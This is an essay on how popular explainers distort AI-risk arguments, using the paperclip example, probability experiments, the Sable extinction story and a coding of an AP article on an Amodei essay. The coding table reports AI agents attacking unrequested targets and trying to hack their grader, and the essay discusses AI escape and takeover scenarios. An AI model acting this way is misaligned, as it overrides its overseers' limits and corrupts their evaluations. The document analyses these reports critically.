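| Bostrom, on motives | Left open | A superintelligence could have almost any goal | Giving it a goal that includes human welfare |
| Bostrom, on programmers | A design mistake | Well-meaning people could build in the wrong goal | Designing its goals correctly |
| Popular version | A careless order | AI may follow instructions too literally | Wording instructions carefully |
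| Yudkowsky's later account | The AI's own internal processes | Choosing the right goal isn't enough | Learning how to make AI adopt the goal people choose |

In the popular version, the AI misunderstands its orders. A good objection to that story is that an AI intelligent enough to take over the world would surely understand that the factory owner didn't want this outcome. The objection has little force against Yudkowsky's version, because a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else.

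Bostrom's paper doesn't distinguish inner from outer alignment, so reading Yudkowsky's explanation back into it would also be a mistake. The explanation is a later account of what Yudkowsky intended, and the wiki gives it second-hand. An edit history on the Alignment Forum shows that the entry stated the intended lesson as fact until an editor added "Yudkowsky has since stated". The entry also used to trace the idea to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in about 2003, but now traces it to a mailing list where Yudkowsky had posted. An explainer can avoid the question of who originated the idea by saying "Bostrom used the example in 2003" rather than "Bostrom invented it".

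The paperclip example can also distract readers from the point it illustrates. The ABC News article begins by listing three ways AI could wipe out humanity: designing an unstoppable disease, starting a nuclear war, or turning the Earth into paperclip factories, "as one thought experiment goes". Diseases and wars are methods of killing people, but making paperclips is a goal. An AI with that goal might well use a disease to achieve it. The closing phrase marks the factories as hypothetical, but readers could still take them for a third forecast.

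Almost nobody thinks AI will literally turn the world into paperclips. One LessWrong commenter calls the scenario a good story for newcomers but adds, "Nobody believes that this is exactly what will happen". The story illustrates Bostrom's general claim about goals, so proving the story impossible would not refute the claim. Larson makes a more serious criticism, that we learn less about AI from such thought experiments than about "our own intuitions and fears". An imagined machine can show that an intelligent system might lack good intentions, but we can't use it to estimate how often that will happen.

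Bostrom's 2003 paper argues that humanity should probably build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help prevent other disasters, such as the misuse of nanotechnology. This conclusion may surprise readers who know the paper only for its paperclip example.

### Why added detail convinces people

"AI will wipe out humanity with a virus" can't be more likely than "AI will wipe out humanity", because a virus is only one of the ways it could happen. In general, the probability that A and B both happen is P(A) × P(B | A), which is never greater than P(A). Each added detail can lower the probability but not raise it, and the same is true of each step added to Carlsmith's argument.

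People often judge a specific claim more probable than the general claim that includes it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They told students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

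Some respondents may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist, since people read meaning into what a speaker leaves out. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the first option to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, and 57% still gave the wrong answer.

Another of their experiments is closer to the debate about AI because it involved forecasts. In 1982, they asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chance of events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Each person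 saw only one version, so nobody could have misread one option by comparing it with the other.

The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine. A detailed account of how AI takes over could have the same effect. Readers might judge a takeover more likely than they would after reading the general argument, even though the account describes only one way it could happen.

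Detail can also put people off. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens under the heading "Really? Really?" with a passage from "AI 2027", a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In the passage, an AI infects almost everyone with biological weapons and then triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, while drones kill the survivors.

Pinker is fair to examine those details, because "AI 2027" was a forecast rather than a thought experiment. But the passage comes from one of the scenario's endings. Pinker reports that Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. That estimate covers every route to extinction, so the chance of this particular one must be lower. Finding the chemical spray absurd is a reason to doubt that ending, but only a weak reason to doubt Alexander's estimate.

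### One case beside the statistics

A single case can also influence readers more than the figures printed beside it. In a 1980 experiment by Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett, people read a vivid article about a woman who had spent many years on welfare. Some also read that recipients of her age typically stayed on welfare for 15 years, while others read that the average was two years, which made her highly unusual. Both groups formed similarly unfavourable views of welfare recipients.

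Researchers have found similar effects in news stories. In *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports*, Rhonda Gibson and Dolf Zillmann (1994) had people read versions of a magazine article about carjacking that differed in how badly the victims they described were hurt. People who read about victims being killed gave higher estimates of how often carjackings end in death, although the article also gave general information about how rare such deaths were.

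In *The Utility of Exemplars in Persuasive Communications* (1994), Hans-Bernd Brosius and Anke Bathelt found a similar result with opinions. Their reports said how many people held each view and then quoted a few individuals. When the quotations didn't match the overall figures, participants' estimates of public opinion followed the quotations more closely than the figures. The quotations had less influence on participants' own opinions.

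*When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts*, a 2020 meta-analysis by Traci Freling and colleagues, found that statistics influenced people more than anecdotes did when people were less emotionally involved. Anecdotes had more influence when the issue involved a severe threat, people's health or the participants themselves. Human extinction is among the most severe threats, so writers explaining AI risk have good reason to be careful with stories.

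These experiments don't carry over perfectly to AI risk, because carjackings have a known death rate, while nobody can calculate the rate of AI takeovers from past cases. A vivid AI story might instead overshadow the author's own estimate and caveats. If a video spent half an hour on a rogue AI and one sentence on the author's view that such an event is unlikely, many viewers would probably remember only the rogue AI.

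### The extinction story in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its developers' control and eventually wipes out humanity. Marcus calls the book the best attempt he has seen to explain how this could happen, but finds that part "weak" and "unconvincing". He argues that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted power, someone would still need to explain how this leads to every human dying. He has "never, ever seen" an advocate do so with sophistication. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also calls the book's argument "not well developed" and criticizes its middle section as a science fiction scenario.

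Coxon partly concedes the point. ABC News quotes him as saying he needs to get better at explaining exactly how AI would end humanity, but that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Resources for Part II*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the story "isn't a prediction" and that a few plausible choices are enough to make any particular path very unlikely. The book's *Why did you pick this setup?* adds that they chose an early starting date because it made the story easier to write. They expect the real future to be full of strange details that would make a story harder to believe, so they call their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Tversky and Kahneman similarly found that a scenario can become easier to believe as it becomes less likely to happen.

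The main defence is that an outcome can be predictable even when the path to it isn't. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish. Anyone can predict that it will win, but an ordinary player can't predict its moves, because that would require being at least as good at chess as Stockfish.

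A general claim can be likely even when every specific example of it is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 routes to extinction, only one of which can happen, and that each has a probability of 0.9%. A prediction of any particular route is then almost certainly wrong, but the chance of extinction is 90%. Ruling out one route would lower that chance only to about 89% if the others kept their probabilities.

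The video series AI in Context changed many details when it retold the story in 40 minutes. Its published list of changes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the makers wanted a simpler plot and an AI closer to current systems. In the book, Sable mostly reasons in strings of numbers and can spread a single mind across a vast number of chips. In the video, it reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. Both versions end in catastrophe, which suggests that these details are only illustrative, but this is weak evidence because writers can choose any ending they like.

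### When an example supports a premise

The arithmetic works only if the routes can fail independently. If all 100 routes require an AI to overcome human resistance, and no AI can, the 90% falls to zero. Marcus doubts this shared step. He thinks people who predict doom underestimate humanity and know little about how wars work.

The chess comparison is also inconclusive. Stockfish reliably wins from an equal position, but a decent amateur could beat it if it started with only a king and three pawns. Before concluding that a superintelligence would win, we need to know how strong its starting position would be, including whether it could get money, machines and human help. The superintelligence would also have to want something that would kill people. Asterisk reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but disagree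 more about whether this would lead to human extinction.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists the book's explicit premises, including that a superintelligent AI "would be capable of destroying humanity if it wanted to". According to Lawfare, the book doesn't settle whether misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity. For readers who doubt this premise, the story of Sable can serve as evidence, because one workable route would be enough to show that extinction is possible. If the route has a gap that nobody can fill, those readers lose a reason to accept the premise.

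Yudkowsky and Soares say that the arguments in Part I, before the story, "are what ultimately carry the case". They cite Chapter 6 in particular against the idea that an AI would be powerless. A critic who wants to refute the book therefore has to answer that chapter as well as the story. But Yudkowsky and Soares also value the story because it makes the danger feel more real to some people. If it persuades a reader that humanity would lose, its weaknesses matter to whether that reader should stay persuaded.

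Marcus is right to ask for a credible route, and a summary shouldn't dismiss his objection as a misunderstanding of an illustration. The authors' inability to give details is hard to interpret, because we would expect it both if a superintelligence could find methods that people can't foresee and if no workable method existed. A fair summary would report that the authors don't predict this particular story, that they argue separately that AI could defeat humanity, and that Marcus finds their account of how it would happen unconvincing.

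The paperclip example is different because Bostrom's claim about goals doesn't depend on anyone ever building a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. For both examples, a checker should read the source to see whether disproving the example would damage the author's own argument. If it would, readers who think so have understood the argument correctly, and the explainer isn't to blame for that impression.

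### Marking an example as one of many

Writers can show that an example is only an example in very few words.

| Wording | Words | What it tells readers |
|---|---|---|
| AI could kill everyone with an engineered virus. | 8 | One method |
| AI could kill everyone, for example with an engineered virus. | 10 | There may be other methods |
| AI could kill everyone in many ways, for example with an engineered virus. | 13 | There are many other methods |
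| AI could kill everyone with an engineered virus, by ruining harvests or in some way nobody has imagined. | 18 | What some of the others might be |

A writer can use "in many ways" or "for example" only if the source supports it. If an author describes a single route and claims nothing about others, "in many ways" makes the argument sound stronger than it is. "For example" is safer, but it would still be wrong if the author thinks a virus is the only realistic method.

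Retelling the paperclip story as "Someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible" turns Bostrom's point into one about careless orders. "An AI's goal could be anything, even making as many paperclips as possible" keeps his claim and is only two words longer.

A longer story probably needs more than a brief label saying "this is only one scenario". People in the carjacking experiment had the general facts and were still swayed by the cases, so a label may not have much effect. A second example that works differently seems more promising, because readers can see which parts change and which stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they had no room for ten stories, but their website sketches three alternative beginnings in fewer than 200 words. In one, a sudden breakthrough produces a much more intelligent AI. In another, progress stalls for years before researchers find a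 better method. In the third, there is no breakthrough, and AI gradually spreads through the economy until it could push people aside. An explainer with room for only one sentence could say that the danger might arrive suddenly, after a long delay, or gradually.

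## Which simplifications are unavoidable and which are optional

A single sentence can't hold everything in a long report, so some loss is unavoidable. But writers also blame lack of space for changes that save no space, such as replacing "could" with "will". Knowing how much a message must lose when it gets shorter helps distinguish the two.

### The least that shortening can cost

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, answered this question for messages made of symbols. His rate-distortion theory deals with messages that someone shortens so much that the receiver can't rebuild them exactly. The rate, R, is the number of bits (ones and zeros) sent for each symbol of the original. The distortion, D, is the average error per symbol in the receiver's version. Shannon proved that for any permitted level of error there is a lowest possible rate, which no method can beat however clever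 it is:

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all ways of turning X into X̂ with an average error of at most D

Here X is an original symbol, X̂ is the receiver's version of it, and I(X; X̂) is the number of bits of information that X̂ contains about X. The formula minimizes that number while keeping X̂ accurate enough.

The simplest case, which Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, works through in detail, is a series of coin flips. Someone flips a fair coin many times and sends the results, and each flip that the receiver gets wrong counts as one error. The formula then becomes

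R(D) = 1 − H(D), where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

The entropy H(D) measures how unpredictable errors are if each flip has a probability D of being wrong. If no errors are allowed, H is 0 and the sender needs one bit per flip, so the message can't be shortened. If half the flips may be wrong, H is 1 and the sender needs no bits, because the receiver can do that well by guessing.

Suppose the sender has 1,000 flips to report but room for only 500 bits. The rate is 0.5, so H(D) must also be 0.5, which makes D about 0.11. Even with the best possible method, the receiver will get about 110 flips wrong on average.

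An obvious method does much worse. The sender could report every other flip and let the receiver assume that each missing flip matched the one before it. Half of those 500 guesses will be wrong, giving 250 errors. The length of the message makes about 110 of them unavoidable, and the method causes the other 140.

The best methods get close to 11% only by encoding many flips together. Krishnamachari shows that a sender with two flips and one bit can't do better than 25%. So how much loss is avoidable depends on both the format and how much the sender cuts.

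### Who decides what counts as an error

If a sender compresses a long series of fair coin flips to half as many bits, the receiver will get at least about 11% of the flips wrong on average. This limit doesn't apply to halving an essay, because coin flips have no pattern, while most essays contain repetition and padding that an editor can cut without losing information. A writer can also tell readers that something is missing. The receiver of the coin flips has to put down heads or tails every time, but someone who reads "for several reasons" knows that there are reasons and that the writer hasn't given them.

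A more important difference is that anyone using the theory must decide in advance how bad each error is. Shannon's *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion* (1959) starts with a table that rates how bad it is for the receiver to mistake one letter for another. For coin flips the table is trivial, because every wrong flip is equally bad.

Nobody has such a table for arguments about AI, and the harm from each simplification would depend on what readers plan to do. Changing Carlsmith's "by 2070" to "this century" hardly matters to a student who wants to understand his reasoning, but it could matter to an official deciding how urgently to fund research. Leaving out his premise about incentives may do an engineer no harm, but it could be a serious loss for a legislator, since laws can change companies' incentives.

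A writer rarely knows who all the readers will be, but some errors, such as presenting a possible disaster as certain, are harmful to almost any reader.

### A test at equal length

Nobody can calculate how good a summary of a given length could be, the way Shannon could for coin flips, but a writer can test whether a fault is optional by trying to write a better version. If a version that is just as short and readable avoids the fault, it was optional. If every attempt runs longer, reads worse or loses something more important, the fault was probably unavoidable at that length.

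One good rewrite shows that a fault was optional, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it was unavoidable, because a better writer might succeed. *KISS AI Safety*, a 2026 post that urges people to keep the case for AI safety simple, contains an accidental example. It argues that climate change is harder to explain, and challenges readers to describe the greenhouse effect in four sentences, which it says they probably can't do. A commenter did so, explaining that carbon dioxide lets visible light in but blocks infrared on its way out, so the Earth warms until it loses as much energy as it receives, much as water rises in a sink with a partly blocked drain.

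Invented sentences show what it costs to repair each of the five faults.

| Fault | Faulty version | Repaired version | Change in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | AI will escape human control | AI could escape human control | 0 |
| Collapsed conditional | Superintelligence will kill everyone | Building superintelligence would kill everyone | +1 |
| Merged arguments | Terrorists could get AI and it could take over | Terrorists could misuse AI, or it could take over | 0 |
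| Added motive and date | Vengeful AI could seize power by 2030 | AI could seize power | −3 |
| Example in place of a general claim | AI could kill everyone with an engineered virus | AI could kill everyone, perhaps with an engineered virus | +1 |

Together, the repairs shorten the text by one word. Added motives and dates are the hardest distortions to excuse, since removing them always makes a text shorter. Repairing other distortions can lengthen it. For example, adding Yudkowsky and Soares's other condition, "with today's methods", to the sentence about superintelligence takes three more words. A headline may not have room for them, but an article does.

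The test applies to what readers learn, so a summary doesn't need to keep every hedging word. The Gulte headline about Amodei still fails the test, because it had room for "could" instead of "will".

A one-sentence summary can't include a whole argument. Listing Carlsmith's six premises takes a paragraph, and giving his probabilities and explaining that each depends on the earlier premises takes another. A writer with one sentence has to leave these out, along with his definitions, the evidence for each premise and most of the objections, but can still mention that they exist. For example, the writer can add "in six steps" to get "Carlsmith argues in six steps that AI could permanently disempower humanity", so that readers know there is more to examine before they accept or reject the conclusion. This adds only three words.

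*Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Kristina Gligorić and Robert West, 2019) separated the effect of length from that of careless retelling. Online workers shortened abstracts of medical papers in stages, each working from the previous person's summary. Other workers cut the original abstract straight to the final length, which allowed a comparison of equally short texts. Errors built up along the chains, and the abstracts' conclusions suffered most. However, chains with good intermediate summaries ended with less distortion than the direct versions.

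When a story about AI becomes distorted after passing through several outlets, it is hard to blame length alone. A journalist who reads the original essay avoids other people's mistakes, but a careful summary can be a better starting point than a long, difficult source. Workers who rewrote the text in their own words distorted its meaning less than those who only selected words from it, so keeping the author's phrases doesn't guarantee accuracy.

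### What one sentence can hold

A single sentence can convey a substantial claim about AI risk. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

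The sentence avoids all five faults, mostly by claiming little. The word "risk" leaves open how likely extinction is. The sentence gives no date, motive or example of how AI might kill people. It uses neither the misuse argument nor the loss-of-control argument, so it doesn't merge them, and people who fear either engineered diseases or an AI takeover could sign it. A reporter who wrote that the signatories expect AI to escape human control would be adding an argument that many of them may accept but none endorsed by signing.

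Comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war shows how much priority the signatories wanted it to have. It doesn't mean they consider the dangers equally likely, although a quick reader could easily take it that way.

The main sentence of the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, is 30 words long. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The extra eight words make room for a policy and two conditions for ending it.

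Those conditions are easy to omit. "Experts call for ban on superintelligence" suggests a permanent ban, but "Experts call for conditional superintelligence ban" avoids this in the same number of words. Naming the conditions takes more words, and a hasty attempt can get them wrong. For example, "until it is proven safe" replaces consensus with proof and leaves out the public.

Neither sentence gives reasons for its claim, such as why extinction is possible or why a ban would help. The short preamble to the statement on superintelligence lists concerns ranging from people losing their economic role to extinction, but it doesn't explain how any of them would come about. One sentence seems to have room for a claim, its strength and perhaps a couple of conditions. A writer who adds the reasons too will probably have to collapse or merge them.

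### Whether caveats cost coverage

A campaigner might accept that "could" is as short as "will" but insist that it works less well because journalists ignore cautious claims. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) tested a version of this belief in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*. They added 534 press releases from leading journals to the university releases from their 2014 study of exaggeration, which gave them 996 releases and 1,250 news stories. They looked for caveats, such as a statement that scientists still needed to find out whether vitamin D itself prevents bowel cancer.

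| | Release had a caveat | Release had no caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Releases giving advice that led to news | 48% | 56% |
| Releases about correlations that led to news | 63% | 47% |
| News stories with a caveat about the advice | 47% | 8.5% |
| News stories with a caveat about the cause | 46% | 10% |

Releases with caveats about causes received more coverage than those without. Releases with caveats about advice received slightly less, but there were only 29, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Journalists were far more likely to include a caveat if the release had one. The paper's abstract and results section give different odds ratios for this effect (9.5 and 7.6 for causal claims), so the percentages are safer to quote.

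The evidence is weaker than the total of 996 suggests. The researchers could check for caveats about advice in only 188 releases and caveats about causes in 428, and about one in seven of these had any. Sumner and colleagues warn that journalists might start ignoring caveats if every release had them. The releases with caveats may also have been better written or about more interesting research. Even when a release contained a caveat, more than half of the resulting stories left it out.

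The study also found no clear sign that exaggeration attracts coverage. Releases with exaggerated advice led to news less often than the rest (34% against 53%), while releases with exaggerated causal claims led to news more often (66% against 49%). The second difference could be chance, because only 35 releases exaggerated a cause, but the study can't rule out that overstating causes substantially increases coverage.

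On social media, expressing uncertainty does seem to reduce sharing slightly. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, used software to rate how uncertain more than two million tweets about research sounded. Among tweets by the same person, those rated one standard deviation more uncertain received about 4% fewer retweets. The software's ratings agreed only moderately with people's, so the true effect may be somewhat different.

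In a follow-up experiment, 292 people were less willing to share uncertain messages than certain ones, and trusted them less. This is better evidence of cause and effect, but the messages were extreme. One original tweet said a study showed that a probiotic "may increase" amino acid absorption. In the certain version, the study "unequivocally demonstrates" that the probiotic "significantly enhances" absorption, while in the uncertain version it "suggests" that the probiotic "might potentially enhance" it. The experiment compared an exaggeration with a sentence more hedged than the original, so it doesn't show how a single accurate "may" would affect sharing or trust.

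These studies cover science news, and a warning that AI might kill everyone may attract attention however carefully it is worded. Coxon's post was widely read even though it said only that AI "could" do so.

### Whether caveats cost trust

People who admit uncertainty may also worry about looking incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, found that whether they look incompetent depends on how they admit it. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text with a statistic about unemployment, tigers or global warming. For example, some read that about 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed, others also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

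| Average rating | No uncertainty | Range | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range had no significant effect on either kind of trust. The vague sentence reduced trust in the number considerably and trust in the writers slightly, but a second experiment confirmed only the effect on the number. Accuracy would do real harm if readers trusted writers less for being honest, but a number that might be wrong deserves less trust than an exact one, and readers who realise this have learned something true.

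This is another reason to quote an author's probability where there is one, though the experiment may not fully apply to AI risk arguments. It was about present and past facts, whereas AI risk is about the future. It also expressed doubt in a whole sentence, "it could be somewhat higher or lower", which draws much more attention to doubt than a "could" inside a warning. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes earlier research in which words such as "may" and "possibly" made statements seem more complex but no less credible.

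Who expresses the doubt matters as well. For the dissertation *Simplifying Science*, Jensen (2007) gave 910 students cancer news articles that differed in how much uncertainty they contained and who expressed it. The students trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when an article contained more uncertainty and attributed it to the scientists who had done the research rather than to outsiders. An explainer could similarly write "Carlsmith himself doubts one of his premises", which is more informative than "critics have doubts" and no longer than most ways of expressing doubt.

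Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies found no effect. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that admitting gaps in knowledge made communicators slightly more credible, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, while reporting disagreement among experts made people's attitudes slightly less favourable, by a similar amount. Experts disagree a great deal about AI, so writers who report this may lose a little support, but the loss is too small to justify hiding the disagreement.

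Averages can hide differences between readers. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, proposed that people trust a hedged claim less if it supports what they already believe. If so, a careful warning about AI may seem evasive to someone who already fears AI but refreshing to a sceptic.

Stating uncertainty can also help a writer keep readers' trust if a claim turns out to be wrong. Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, had 800 people read a fictitious health authority's announcement that a new vaccine was not linked to heart inflammation, and studied what happened to trust when the finding changed. Communicating uncertainty at the start protected against a loss of trust. Anyone who writes that AI "will" take over the internet within a year similarly risks losing readers'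 trust if it doesn't.

Extra hedges can still do harm. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) reports that when the CDC framed vaccine information in terms of uncertainty, people had more doubts and were less willing to get vaccinated. Because hedges change what people believe and do, a simplified version should keep the original author's hedges and not add new ones.

### "You have about five words"

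Some people think the real limit on length is much tighter than a sentence. In *You Get About Five Words*, the LessWrong writer Raemon argued in 2019 that the more people someone wants to coordinate, the less that person can tell them. Talking to one colleague for three hours every working day adds up to 4.3 million words a year. Ten people might read a couple of books, a thousand might read one blog post, and for larger groups, "You have about five words."

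The post opens with a warning that the numbers are "made up and/or sketchily sourced". Raemon later said that the post was written more for poetry than for clarity, but remained fairly confident that the limit for very large groups is about five words, give or take two, because people can hold only a few ideas in mind at once. Raemon was much less sure how quickly the limit shrinks as a group grows. One reader objected that millions of people recite a 245-word creed twice a day. Raemon accepted that a community can teach a long text with special effort, and restated the claim to cover cases where nobody makes that effort.

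The claim is about what a crowd will remember and act on together, not what one person will read, so it gives no reason to cut an article to five words. It does suggest that writers should assume most people will remember only a fragment, and should check that the fragment isn't misleading. A reviewer of the post described the problem as making longer texts whose five-word versions "can do a reasonable substitute job when needed". One of the reviewer's examples was "Default AI destroys all value", which is an extreme claim, though "default" implies that people can still change the outcome.

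*KISS AI Safety* recommends a pitch of four sentences instead of five words. It suggests saying that big companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build machines smarter than us, that nobody understands how these machines work, that they lie, cheat and manipulate, and that if this stays true "we will either lose control of our future or all die".

The 51-word pitch keeps a condition and uses no jargon. It expresses its author's own view, so it can't misreport anyone. But an explainer presenting it as what AI researchers think would need to make three changes: add "fully" before "understands", add "sometimes" before "lie", and replace "will either" with "could". Cutting the unnecessary "currently" from the opening sentence would bring it back to 51 words.

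The post also recommends comparing AI with the *Terminator* films, because people already know the story of machines that escape human control. It suggests correcting the details by saying that there would be no robot skeletons and that AI would probably create a "supervirus". But the comparison may still suggest that AI would be hostile, since the films' machines are enemies of humanity, and the correction replaces one vivid method of attack with another. The post's own summary, that we made something more powerful than ourselves and can no longer control it, is just as simple and needs no correction.

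Linch (2026), writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, also finds many introductions to AI risk too complicated, because they rely on insider jargon, sound like science fiction or stop to explain how they differ from other people's arguments. Linch then wrote a simpler one but admitted that it still contained unnecessary details, because it wasn't entertaining without them. This is a fair reason to keep a detail, since a version too dull to finish is less readable.

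Short texts can also fail because the writer cuts words without considering what readers need to know. A critic on LessWrong described a campaign poster that tried to distinguish narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from general AI, which does many. According to the poster, narrow AI learns chess by playing it, while general AI invents a chess program and uses it as a tool. The critic's partner thought this meant that general AI is AI that makes chess programs. The critic wrote a longer replacement that stated the difference directly.

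The same critic rewrote the comparison between humans and apes from Grace and Young's list of ten arguments, in which an orangutan uses a stick to "control" juice and humans control the orangutan. The rewrite says that chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people can destroy their habitats or put them in zoos because people are more intelligent. The juice was optional because it took up space without helping anyone understand the danger, but the role of intelligence was worth explaining.

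### Effective, honest or both

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the pressure to simplify in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said that scientists are bound to tell the whole truth, including all their doubts, but that they also want to prevent a disaster. To do that they need public support and therefore media coverage, so, he said, they have to offer "scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist must decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", adding, "I hope that means being both."

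Critics have often quoted the passage without its last sentence, and the omission makes Schneider seem to recommend dishonesty. He complained about this in a 1996 reply in the American Physical Society's newsletter. The omission is hard to defend under the equal-length test, because the quotation already runs to several sentences and the missing one has only six words and bears directly on the accusation.

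Even with the sentence restored, Schneider's passage still says that scientists have to make little mention of their doubts, and his hope that they can be both effective and honest doesn't withdraw that. A critic who quotes the full passage can still fairly ask how someone who hides doubts could be both.

In his reply, Schneider said scientists can avoid this problem by using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and by writing at several lengths, from newspaper columns to books, so that anyone who wants the caveats can find them. The longer works help only readers who look for them, so their existence can justify leaving six premises out of a column but not changing "could" to "will".

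The bind also looks less severe than Schneider supposed. It exists only if expressing doubts reduces coverage, and Sumner and colleagues found no sign of this in health news. Stavrova and colleagues found a drop of a few per cent on social media. Giving up accuracy to avoid so small a drop is a poor trade for a campaigner, even leaving honesty aside.

In *The Ethics of Scientific Communication under Uncertainty* (2014), Robert Keohane, Melissa Lane and Michael Oppenheimer tried to replace Schneider's personal balance with shared principles. They name five: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, transparency about how scientists reached their conclusions, and a statement of how uncertain those conclusions are. They say some of these matter in themselves, while others are means to an end, and communicators may trade those off against each other.

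Their main example is a forecast that misled by leaving something out. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range excluded any future increase in the speed of ice flowing into the sea, because scientists could not yet estimate it well. The panel said so, but people who saw only the numbers could take 59 centimetres as the worst case and build their sea walls to match. Including "not counting faster ice flow" would have added five words to a headline. Carlsmith's 5% needs a similar warning because it covers only one route to catastrophe, and writing "at least 5%" adds only two words.

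## Coding a news explainer against its source

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday, September 12, 2026, and reporters summarised it within hours. The Associated Press issued several versions of its article that day, the last of which was *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (Choe, 2026). The article's account of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down is short enough to check claim by claim.

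The first reason is that AI is speeding up its own development, and the second is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei explains them in just under 290 words. Choe retells them in four sentences totaling 95 words, in an article that also covers resignations, the companies' plans to sell shares and Amodei's proposals.

### Fifteen claims

A checker has to split the passage into claims and decide how to code them before comparing the texts. Here, a claim counts as kept if readers would learn it from the article, even if it is reworded or comes from someone other than Amodei. If the article folds one claim into another, the first counts as merged and the second gets its own code.

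| | Claim in Amodei's essay | What Choe reports | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI has advanced drastically faster since about this summer | Development is "fast-moving" | Weakened |
| 2 | The main cause is AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI | The growing ability, but not what it has caused | Weakened |
| 3 | This is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic | Nothing | Omitted |
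| 4 | Unchecked, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI | A direct quotation | Kept |
| 5 | Companies must pursue it very carefully, if at all | A direct quotation | Kept |
| 6 | OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack | OpenAI's system hacked another company "on its own" | Kept |
| 7 | The agents acted as a fanatically devoted group and sacrificed themselves for it | Nothing | Omitted |
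| 8 | They tried to hack into the program grading them | OpenAI's statement that its AI found information it could use to cheat | Weakened |
| 9 | Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal | Nothing | Omitted |
| 10 | A more capable swarm, about as misaligned, could have caused a catastrophe | Only the warning in claim 11 | Merged |
| 11 | In 6 to 12 months, such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet | AI could be capable of leading a swarm that could do so | Kept |
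| 12 | It would use a botnet and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Nothing | Omitted |
| 13 | The damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails | Nothing | Omitted |
| 14 | Similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic | Nothing | Omitted |
| 15 | Every leading AI company should act as if the incident had happened to it | Nothing | Omitted |

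The totals are:

| Code | Number of claims | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 4 | 4, 5, 6, 11 |
| Weakened | 3 | 1, 2, 8 |
| Strengthened | 0 | None |
| Merged | 1 | 10 |
| Omitted | 7 | 3, 7, 9, 12, 13, 14, 15 |

Choe left out nearly half of the claims, but that alone doesn't make the article unfaithful, since any version a third as long would leave out a lot. Most of the omissions don't mislead readers about Amodei. Readers still learn that he wants a slowdown, that he fears AI will improve itself beyond people's control, and roughly what he thinks a swarm could do and when.

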